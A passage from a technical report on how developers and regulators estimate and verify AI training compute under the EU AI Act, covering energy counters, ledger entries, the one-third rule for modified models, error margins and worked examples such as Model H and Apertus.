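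Most trackers take their readings from the same sources. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of these tools, explains that Carbontracker reads GPU power through NVML and uses Intel's RAPL interface for the processor and memory. Carbontracker then adjusts for the data centre's overheads and the local grid's carbon emissions. Zeus also reads GPU power through NVML, and can try different batch sizes and power limits to reduce the energy used in training.

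CodeCarbon, another widely used tracker, reads NVML and RAPL when it can. When it can't, it looks up the hardware's thermal design power, roughly the most a chip should draw under sustained load, and assumes the hardware draws half of that, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). The energy figure is then the running time multiplied by a constant, however hard the chips worked, so it can't be used to check utilisation.

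### How accurate the energy readings are

NVML reports a chip's current power and a running total of the energy it has used. On recent chips, the power reading is an average over one second. A developer can read the running total at the start and end of a job. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the running total because one-second averages are too coarse for short bursts of work.

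*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre chips have the running energy total, but many workstation and consumer cards don't. For one type of card, nvidia-smi's list of available readings wrongly suggested that the counter was missing, and the researchers found it only by querying NVML directly. Their software labels every energy figure with the method that produced it and never treats zero as a measurement. A developer's compute record could do the same, since a failed counter recorded as zero would look like an idle chip.

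*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested nvidia-smi's power readings on more than 70 GPUs against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the readings covered only 25% of the running time. In one test on an A100, repeated runs of the same kernel gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. The paper also found an error of about ±5%, or ±35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA had claimed ±5 watts.

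The missing 75% may matter less for a training run that lasts months than these results suggest, because the sampled moments should be representative unless the training steps repeat in sync with the sampling. A longer run won't reduce the 5% error, because a sensor that reads too high will keep doing so. Across thousands of chips, some of these errors should cancel out if they vary randomly from one chip to the next.

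AMD's chips have their own power and energy sensors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares those on the MI250X and MI300 with sensors elsewhere in the machine, and describes itself as one of the first studies to do so.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon against a wall-socket meter. He ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. CodeCarbon consistently underestimated the energy by 20–30%. A simpler method, which multiplies the running time by a fixed power, was wrong by up to 40% in either direction. Part of that error probably arose because he assumed a fixed 300 watts for the GPU, which Nvidia rates at 450 watts.

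CodeCarbon's shortfall comes largely from parts whose energy use it can't read, such as the power supply and cooling. This matters for estimating carbon emissions but much less for estimating compute, because those parts perform no training operations. A developer that wants to estimate compute should use the GPUs' energy alone. Fischer tested only finished models on a single machine, so his percentages may not apply to training on a large cluster.

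### From energy to operations

To turn energy into compute, a developer needs to know how many operations its chips perform per joule, the unit of energy equal to one watt for one second. It can find this by running a few training steps with a known number of FLOP and measuring the energy. Suppose the result is 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, and the H100s in the earlier example drew 600 watts on average. Over 370,000 GPU-hours, they would use 8.0 × 10^11 joules, or 222 megawatt-hours. The estimate would be:

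(8.0 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^11) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This works only while the chips do the same kind of work as in the measured steps. Enskat and Wiesner found that GPUs processing one text per batch drew about 60% as much power as GPUs processing 128, although their MFU was below 1.3%. The chips spent most of their time moving data, which also takes energy, and did less than a tenth as many operations per joule. Generating text is often limited by memory in a similar way, so a developer that applied measurements from ordinary training steps to synthetic data generation could greatly overstate the compute.

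Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from MFU with a straight line, which fitted each type of GPU reasonably well. Estimating compute from power means using the line in reverse, which magnifies the errors. On the A100, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts, and the power predictions were wrong by 11% on average. At 300 watts, that is an error of 33 watts, or about 7 points of MFU, so the compute estimate for a run at 35% MFU would be wrong by a fifth. On AMD's MI210, each point added only 1.2 watts, so an error of 25 watts would shift the MFU estimate by about 20 points.

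Fitting a separate line for each combination of chip, precision and batch size reduced the average error in predicted power to about 1%. But each line was fitted to only six configurations, all on a single chip and with models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. A developer that knows its settings could calibrate the same way on its own cluster, where chips also use energy while they exchange data and wait for each other. An outside party that sees only the electricity use would have to guess those settings.

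## Adding up restarts, training phases and fine-tuning

Formulas, counters and chip logs usually measure one job, a single run of a program on a set of chips. The EU threshold applies to a model, and a large model takes many jobs to produce. To turn job logs into a total for the model, a developer needs a ledger with an entry for each block of work. Companies may not keep one yet. Erben and colleagues suspect that internal compute estimates are less formal and harder to trace than regulation would require.

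The ledger has to include compute used before pre-training and after release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats all the provider's later work on it, even after release, as part of the same model. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later spends 2.5 × 10^24 on an update. On this reading, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, although a provider could object that recital 111 mentions only activities before deployment. Some entries will also predate the lifecycle, because a developer may generate private synthetic data long before pre-training starts.

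### Restarts

After a crash, the program resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps it had taken since then. The first attempt at those steps contributed nothing to the final model because the crash erased its results. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention this case, but its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving out the first attempt.

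The amount of work lost to failures depends on how often the program saves checkpoints. If something fails every three hours, as in the training of Llama 3, and the program saves every ten minutes, each failure loses five minutes of work on average, or about 3% of the run. With hourly checkpoints, the loss would be 17%. Engineers also sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint because training has become unstable, which can discard days of work.

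Chip hours include the steps lost in a crash, but the running total that Hugging Face's Trainer restores from the checkpoint does not. A gap of a few percent between the two may therefore come from crashes rather than from an error in either figure.

A developer can make a much larger mistake when combining the totals from different sessions. For example, software might log 2, 5 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of a run's three sessions. If these are running totals, the run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding them gives 1.6 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the run above the EU threshold. If the software starts from zero each session, it logs 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 for the same run, and a developer that takes only the last figure reports less than half the correct total. The same mistakes can happen when a run is spread over several clusters, because each cluster's log may cover the whole run or only that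 cluster's share.

### Work outside the training program

In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its attempts in separate inference software built to produce text quickly, and the training program counts only the compute used for training. By the short formula, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, the training log omits a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, generation takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training, and the log omits 57% of the compute.

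Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how many jobs a single phase can involve. Erben and colleagues describe how the institute used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers:

1. The developer collects a set of prompts.
2. The model and a pool of other models answer them.
3. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers.
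4. The developer pairs useful answers with less useful ones.
5. A saved copy of the model calculates how likely it is to give each answer.
6. The model trains on the pairs.

The fifth step can run as a separate job or inside the training program, so two developers could do identical work and have it recorded in different logs.

The compute used in these later phases varies a lot. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. The estimate is rough because they had to guess the batch size. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 20% of its compute. Omitting a phase as small as Llama's fine-tuning from a ledger would have little effect, but omitting one as large as DeepSeek-R1's post-training would use up most of the Commission's 30%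 margin.

Training on very long texts needs its own entry too, with the text lengths, because each token takes more operations.

### Merged models and shared ancestors

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three fine-tuned versions with 0.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their weights. Each version has a total of 6.5 × 10^24. Adding the three totals gives 1.95 × 10^25, but this counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues advise counting a shared base once and adding the work unique to each version, which gives 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission's rule on existing weights doesn't state this explicitly, but it makes sense because the developer trained the base only once.

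To calculate the total correctly, a developer has to work backward from the final model. The developer lists every job that produced weights or private data for the model, traces each job back to its own inputs, and counts each job once. This is only possible if the ledger records each job's inputs and outputs.

The same job can also count toward several models. If the developer releases two products built on the same base, each product's total includes the full 6 × 10^24. The sum of a company's model totals can therefore exceed the compute it has used and need not match its cloud bills.

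### What an entry needs

Erben and colleagues list what providers should keep for regulators: the cluster used in each phase, utilisation, training time, the estimation method with its assumptions, and the model's architecture. The list omits the number of tokens, which their architecture-based formula requires. It also omits lineage, meaning the models and data that a job started from.

Developers already store some of this in experiment trackers. Two common ones, the open-source MLflow and the commercial service Weights & Biases, record a training run's settings, tags, measurements, and start and end times.

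| Part of an entry | What trackers and checkpoints usually hold | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Links between runs and files, if engineers register the files | Links from data-generation jobs to the models that used the data |
| Purpose | Free-text tags | A fixed set of labels, and the reason for any change |
| Chips and time | Start and end times, and often the type of GPU | Chip hours for inference jobs, and gaps between sessions |
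| Steps and tokens | Step number, and sometimes tokens processed | Generated and discarded tokens, text lengths, and lost steps |
| Compute | A total, if the training program calculates one | Whether the total covers one session or the whole run |
| Method | Settings and often the version of the code | The formula or counter used, and what it leaves out |
| Uncertainty | Nothing by default | A range, and the reason for it |

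Both trackers can also log GPU readings, but the utilisation they show is normally the NVML figure, which isn't suitable as U in the hardware formula. Checkpoints are a poor place to keep the only copy of a total, because developers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space.

The ledger should also include planned jobs. If completed jobs total 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer has committed to another 3.1 × 10^24, the developer already knows that the model will pass 10^25, and the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins.

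An error range for each entry shows where better measurement would help. Suppose a model's pre-training took 20 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%, its reinforcement learning took 4 × 10^24, give or take 25%, and its synthetic data took 1 × 10^24, give or take 100%. Each entry could be wrong by 1 × 10^24 FLOP. If all three errors point the same way, the total of 25 × 10^24 is off by 12%. If they are independent, a typical combined error is about 7%. Halving the 5% error in pre-training would reduce the error in the total as much as halving the 100% error in synthetic data.

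### The one-third rule for modified models

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

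A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and its new training data. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

The line is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. For full fine-tuning, in which all the parameters can change, the number of parameters cancels out:

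6 × P × D(new) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original), so D(new) > ⅓ × D(original)

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. Training a small LoRA adapter takes only about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so the modifier would then need more than 7.5 trillion tokens.

The original developer may not have published its compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

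| Original model | Line for the modification |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The choice of row can decide the outcome. Fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^11) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

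This is above the default threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. But if the original developer has documented a training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the modification uses only 2% of that. With a small adapter, the same fine-tuning would take 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the default threshold.

A modifier should therefore look for the original model's parameter and token counts before using a default. Many developers of open models publish both, and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens give the figure of 6.3 × 10^24. The defaults matter more for closed models. But a company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and considers who controls the weights.

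The modifier also needs to label its own work, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts only if the original is a model with systemic risk.

The one-third criterion is hard to reconcile with the rule on existing weights. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by this criterion it isn't a provider and has no duty to notify.

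Compute is also an uncertain guide to how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute. This large gain took far less compute than the one-third threshold, though it was on only one kind of task. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and treat compute and the amount of data as proxies. A legal paper, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, proposes a hybrid test in which compute is one part.

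The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. A company whose modification is far below the threshold can still use a ledger to show why it didn't consider itself a provider.

### AWS's Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter

In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described an open-source tool built around the one-third rule. AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* explains how the tool works with Hugging Face's training software on Amazon's SageMaker service:

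1. Before a job, an optional program estimates the FLOP for full fine-tuning, LoRA and Spectrum, a method that trains only selected parts of a model.
2. During the job, a callback counts the tokens in each batch, leaving out padding, and adds up the counts from all the GPUs. It also monitors the GPUs through NVML.
3. At the end, the callback calculates the compute, compares it with a threshold, and writes the result to a JSON file, a text format that other programs can read. The SageMaker pipeline then copies the record to Amazon's storage and database services.

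Developers turn on the callback with one line in a configuration file. Its main figure is an architecture-based count that allows for frozen parameters but has no term for attention. It also calculates a hardware-based figure that assumes 100% utilisation, and AWS calls this figure an upper bound. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the bound would be two and a half times the real total, so it could reveal a gross error in the main figure but couldn't confirm that the figure is accurate to within 30%.

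The threshold code that AWS published uses 30% instead of the third specified in the Commission's rule. It also has a single default of 3.3 × 10^22, although AWS's explanation mentions the higher default for models with systemic risk.

| Original training compute | Commission's line | AWS's code |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
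| 6 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Most of these differences would only cause false alarms. The exception is the third row, where the tool would not flag a modification of 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP even though it exceeds a third of the original model's training compute. This should be rare, since a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose only in exceptional cases.

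AWS's examples contain larger errors. AWS says that fully fine-tuning a model with 3.21 billion parameters on one million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, but its own formula gives 1.9 × 10^16, a thousandth of that. Its figure for the LoRA example is about 500 times too high. Both mistakes make fine-tuning look closer to the threshold than it is. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, full fine-tuning of this model would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach the default threshold.

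The sample record has problems too. It lists 1.59 billion parameters, half of the model's actual number. This may be because the example uses a version of LoRA that stores frozen parameters in 4 bits. Software often packs two such parameters into one stored value, so counting stored values gives only half the number of parameters. The record also lists 680 million trainable parameters, whereas the adapter in the example settings should have only a few million. The upper bound is also wrong, because it implies a peak speed of about 6 trillion FLOP/s for an Nvidia A10G, whose real peak is several times higher. The record may be only an illustration, but AWS offers no independent test, such as a comparison with an operation counter, to show whether the tool's output is more reliable.

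Even with these errors fixed, the tool would measure the compute used by each job, not the total for a model. AWS says the callback starts counting when training begins and writes its record when training completes, so a job that crashes may leave no record. The tool also compares each job with the threshold separately. If a company fine-tuned a model in ten successive jobs of 10^22 FLOP each, every record would fall below the default threshold, although the jobs together used three times that much. The company could add up the records, since they all go into one database. But the sample record identifies the starting model only by name, and has no fields for the earlier jobs that produced it, the purpose of the work, or the uncertainty of the count.

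## How closely the methods agree, and what that means near a threshold

Erben and colleagues report that architecture-based and hardware-based estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.4 across 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information for both calculations. The standard deviation was 0.68, so for some models the gap was probably more than twofold. They also cite 2022 work in which Epoch AI found that the two methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Jaime Sevilla is an author of both studies, and both rely on Epoch AI's data, so the 2022 finding adds little independent support.

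The 23 pairs of estimates also fitted a straight line well, with an R² of 0.897, so one estimate accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. But R² doesn't show whether the estimates are equal. It would be 1 even if every hardware-based estimate were exactly twice the architecture-based one.

In both studies, the researchers compared figures they had calculated from papers and other published information, and didn't test logging software against a known total. Published information often leaves out utilisation. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of why training compute has grown. When the figure is missing, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. When a developer publishes its utilisation, the figure is often MFU, so the two estimates aren't independent.

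The 1.4 figure is therefore a rough guide to what outsiders can calculate, and a developer with complete logs may do better or worse. In Epoch AI's database, the highest confidence rating, "Confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the recorded one. Epoch AI gives this rating even to figures that developers reported directly.

### Newer comparisons

The comparison of 608 training jobs at NVIDIA used measurements instead of published figures. Pedersen and colleagues found several errors, including one in a job training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The training software reported an MFU of 54%, which made the job look like one of the company's most efficient, but the chips' counters gave 26%. The software's formula overstated the FLOP about threefold because it didn't allow for the model compressing its data before some calculations.

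Correcting a threefold error would lower the MFU to about 18%, which is below the counters' figure. That difference may be activation recomputation or other work that MFU leaves out. Comparing two imperfect measurements can therefore make an error look smaller than it is.

Pedersen and colleagues could check one kind of test against a known correct answer, because the sizes of the matrices determine the exact number of operations in a single matrix multiplication. For large matrices with dimensions that suited the chips, the chips performed 2–3% more operations than necessary on average, and at most about 9% more. For large matrices with less convenient dimensions, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%. These errors are small, but a training run also includes crashes, generated text and custom kernels, and no published test checks a whole run against a known correct answer.

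### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Averaging over a long run reduces random errors. For example, NVIDIA's monitoring software reads a chip's clock speed at single moments, but the speed can change several times a second, so some readings are too high and others too low. If each reading is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 readings is off by about 0.1%.

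Systematic errors push every reading in the same direction, so a longer run doesn't reduce them. The table shows how some of them would affect the recorded total for a model whose correct total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The error sizes are invented but plausible.

| Error | Recorded total |
|---|---|
| Counting each multiply-add as one operation | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Missing a custom kernel that performs 30% of the operations | 8.4 × 10^24 |
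| Assuming 30% utilisation when the chips reached 40% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Omitting a phase that used 25% of the compute | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Using an nvidia-smi reading of 90% when the chips reached 40% | 2.7 × 10^25 |

The first four errors would put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

A developer may notice such an error only after many runs. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a project that trained models on tables of data and counted the compute with the calflops library. The library left out the multiplications inside attention, so the researchers had to recalculate the compute for the affected runs with their own formula. By that formula, attention would account for slightly more than half of the total for a model with a width of 512 and a table with 96 columns and 8,000 rows, half of them labelled.

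The Commission's guidelines could lead a provider into a similar error. A footnote says that the short formula, 6PD, suits a model whose number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, because attention is then negligible. Every large language model passes this test, since a billion parameters is far more than one-twelfth of even a million tokens. The footnote should probably refer to the model's width, d, because attention increases the total by a fraction of L/(12d), where L is the number of tokens in the input. For a model with a width of 4,096 and inputs of 131,000 tokens, 6PD would give only about 27% of the correct total, even though the model passes the footnote's test.

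Comparing the two methods exposes a systematic error only if the error affects them differently. If a developer forgets a training phase and calculates both estimates from the same incomplete list of jobs, the estimates will agree but both will be too low. Two errors can also cancel out. A hardware-based estimate that omits a quarter of the chip hours but overstates utilisation by a third gives the correct total.

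### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission allows a 30% margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. The margin is a share of the reported estimate, so the true value can be from 0.7 to 1.3 times that estimate.

| Reported total | True values within the margin | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 | Below |
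| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

A reported total shows whether a model crossed the 10^25 threshold only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25. Between these values, two providers with identical models could both meet the accuracy requirement and still report totals on opposite sides of the threshold. The accuracy margin doesn't change the threshold, so a provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 in good faith may later find, with better measurements, that its model had already passed 10^25.

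The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is also hard to fit within this margin. Suppose they give estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 for a model. If the provider reports the lower figure and the higher one is correct, the true value is 40% above the report, outside the margin. In the reverse case, the true value is about 29% below the report, just inside the margin.

Erben and colleagues proposed that providers calculate both estimates and report their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example it is about 9.5 × 10^24. The higher estimate is 18% above that and the lower one 15% below, so the reported figure meets the requirement whichever estimate is correct. This works when the estimates differ by a factor of up to about 1.7, but not for the twofold gaps that Epoch AI found in 2022. The geometric mean is also a poor choice when the provider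 has good reason to trust one estimate more, because it includes part of the worse estimate's error. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal.

A provider has to document its assumptions. The most important is usually the source of the utilisation figure for a hardware-based estimate, and what the parameter and token counts include for an architecture-based one. Careful documentation can also help a provider near the threshold. If its evidence supports an error of at most 10%, a reported total of up to about 9.1 × 10^24 means that the true total is below the threshold.

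### Checking one of the Commission's own examples

The Commission's Model H shows how much the two methods can differ. It used 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and its estimated total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines describe it as a language model with one billion parameters but don't name it. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, released in September 2024, whose public model card lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip.

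The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, so the short formula gives:

6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives 5.4 × 10^22 for the same model because it rounds the parameter count down to one billion, which alone lowers the result by 19%.

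The simplest explanation for the gap is low utilisation. If the short formula is right, the chips averaged only about 5% of their peak speed, not 50%. Meta's figures for Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model in the same family, also suggest low utilisation, because it has 2.6 times as many parameters but took only 24% more GPU-hours to train. Much of the chip time for both models therefore seems to have gone on work or delays that didn't depend on model size, such as moving data or waiting.

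Distillation may also have contributed to the difference between the estimates. Meta trained both models partly on the scores that two larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave to possible next tokens. The card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating these scores, separately from the training hours. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on all 9 trillion tokens would have taken at least 350,000 GPU-hours at the H100's 16-bit peak speed. Meta must have used it on only part of the data, run it at a lower precision, or done some of the scoring during the hours listed for training. If some of the scoring was done during the training hours, the short formula would leave out compute that the hardware-based estimate includes.

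Attention is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would have to take almost nine times as much compute as the rest of the model.

Meta also mentions pruning, which means removing parts of a trained model to make a smaller one. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the smaller model's cumulative total would include the compute used to train the larger one. Neither figure for Model H includes that compute.

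The choice of method matters here because the results fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. With the short formula, Model H would go from the highest total of the Commission's eight examples to the lowest. The threshold would still be reasonable, since six of the other seven examples are at or above it. But a provider that copied the assumption of 50% utilisation could overstate its compute tenfold. The geometric mean wouldn't help much, since it is about 2.1 × 10^23, three times the short formula's result.

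### Models far from the threshold

For many models, none of this changes which side of the EU threshold they fall on. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained with about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s. Its developers multiplied average speed by chip time for each phase and added the results to get 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. One chip-time entry looks wrong, because 512 GPUs running for 20 hours would give about 10,000 GPU-hours, not the 2,000 listed. The developers say they used "up to" 512 GPUs, which may explain the difference. Even if the entry is wrong, 8,000 more GPU-hours would add only about 3% to the chip time, and the threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is about 175 times the model's total.

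The same total is much closer to the 10^23 threshold, and a 75% error would be enough to put it over. *EngGPT2* classes the model as general-purpose anyway, so its developers accept those duties without relying on the compute figure.

A provider can sometimes show that a run stayed below a threshold without knowing its utilisation. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by training an existing open model further. The company had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and the final run took three weeks. At a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each for 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The run therefore couldn't have reached 10^25 FLOP on its own, although a cumulative total would also have to include the original model's training.

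If a model's compute is ten times above or below a threshold, the errors described here usually won't change which side it falls on, since even a factor of two or three is too small. A larger error could, and the two figures for Model H differ by almost a factor of ten, mainly because of one assumption about utilisation.

### A model close to the threshold

The choice of method matters for Apertus, an open model from a Swiss research initiative. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, counted from the model's architecture. If the true value were 30% higher, it would still be below 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

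The main run also took about 6 million GPU-hours on chips with roughly the same peak speed as an H100. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed for Model H, that comes to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The architecture-based count is more credible because the developers know the parameter and token counts, whereas the 50% is a guess. The two estimates would agree if average utilisation were about 32%, which is normal for a large run.

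The hours are uncertain too. The figure of 6 million GPU-hours excludes failures, downtime and some early performance problems. The developers estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours. At 50% utilisation, that would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Later training has brought the total closer to the threshold. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports another 1.5 million GPU-hours of continued pre-training for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the chips did as much work per hour as in the original run, this added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 8.4 × 10^24. The 1.5 million hours cover only the logged parts of the run and leave out post-training and the extension to longer texts. With a 30% margin, the true total could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25. To rule out a crossing, the developers would need an estimate accurate to within about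 19%, even before adding the missing phases.

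## What a regulator can check in a developer's record

Outsiders can compare two estimates of Apertus's training compute only because its developers published the parameter count, the token count and the chip hours. The comparison is useless if those figures are false, and every record described so far likewise depends on the developer reporting accurately. The developer's own software produces each record, on chips the developer owns or rents, and a high total brings the developer extra duties.

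A regulator with such a record has three separate questions to answer, and software logs help with them to very different degrees.

| Question | What the developer's logs can show | What the regulator needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer calculate the total correctly? | Nearly everything, if the developer kept the inputs | A correct formula and a clear rule on what counts |
| Are the inputs true? | Only whether the logs agree with each other | Records from another company, or access to the chips |
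| Did the developer leave out any runs? | Nothing about a run that nobody logged | Evidence of who has large clusters and how they used them |

The calculation is the easiest part of the record to check, because a regulator with the parameter counts, token counts and text lengths can redo it in minutes. Redoing it would catch a multiply-add counted as one operation instead of two, or the thousandfold error in AWS's published example. The regulator needs the separate entries as well as the final total, because it may disagree with the developer about which work to include.

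In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues concentrate on the other two questions, which they call under-reporting and non-declaring. They discuss many checks but recommend only three: two estimates for every model, a search for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Most of the other checks would need new legal powers or cooperation from other countries.

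### Comparing the developer's own estimates

Under the study's proposal, a provider would report both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. A gap of more than tenfold between them, or a conflict with other information the provider had disclosed, would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to each calculation.

Allowing two estimates to differ by up to a factor of ten is a very loose test. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP from its model's architecture, while its chip hours and utilisation give 4 × 10^25. The second figure is more than four times the first and well above the EU threshold, yet the pair would pass. A stricter test would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the two estimates for the Commission's own Model H differ almost tenfold. A regulator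 could more usefully ask for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of about two, particularly when they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and draw no conclusion about honesty until the provider has answered.

Perfect agreement between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is also worth questioning, because a hardware-based estimate that uses the training software's figure for model FLOPs utilization (MFU) will match the architecture-based count even if that count is wrong.

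Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also make its own estimate by working out chip hours from the energy used in training. The energy data would come from the provider's technical documentation or corporate environmental reports, and would have to separate one run from everything else. Corporate reports are rarely that detailed. At the 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule assumed in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 4.6 gigawatt-hours, which is less than 0.1% of the annual consumption of a company that uses 5 terawatt-hours a year. A meter reading for a single cluster would be much better evidence, especially if it came from the electricity supplier.

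According to the study, a more basic weakness of these comparisons is that a developer could pass all of them by fabricating a consistent set of figures. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

### The documents to keep

The study gives two lists of documents, one for the notification that a provider must send before there is anything to measure and one for later verification. The table combines them, and its last column is an assessment of who else could confirm each item.

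| Item | Forecast, before pre-training | Record, after training | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number and type for each phase, and the network if the run spans several sites | Cluster specifications for each phase | The cloud provider |
| Time | Shortest and longest planned duration, milestones and completion date | Actual duration | The cloud provider |
| Utilisation | Expected MFU and number format, from small experiments | Measured utilisation | Someone with access to the chips' own readings |
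| Model | Architecture and training recipe | Architecture, parameter counts and which parameters are active | Anyone with access to the weights |
| Data | Size of the dataset | Not listed | Nobody, without access to the data and the training logs |
| Method | Assumptions, results of experiments and expected hardware failures | Method and assumptions | Anyone who can redo the calculation |

The number of tokens is the hardest figure to check, because a regulator can't determine it from the finished model. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's published account of training Llama 3 as an example of the documentation they want, but even that account lacks complete information about the dataset.

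They also recommend that a provider notify in stages, first when it has allocated the chips, again in more detail when training is complete, and once more when the model is final. A regulator could then compare each report with the one before. If the chips ran for twice as long as forecast but the declared total hadn't changed, the provider would have to explain why.

### Signatures, hashes and timestamps

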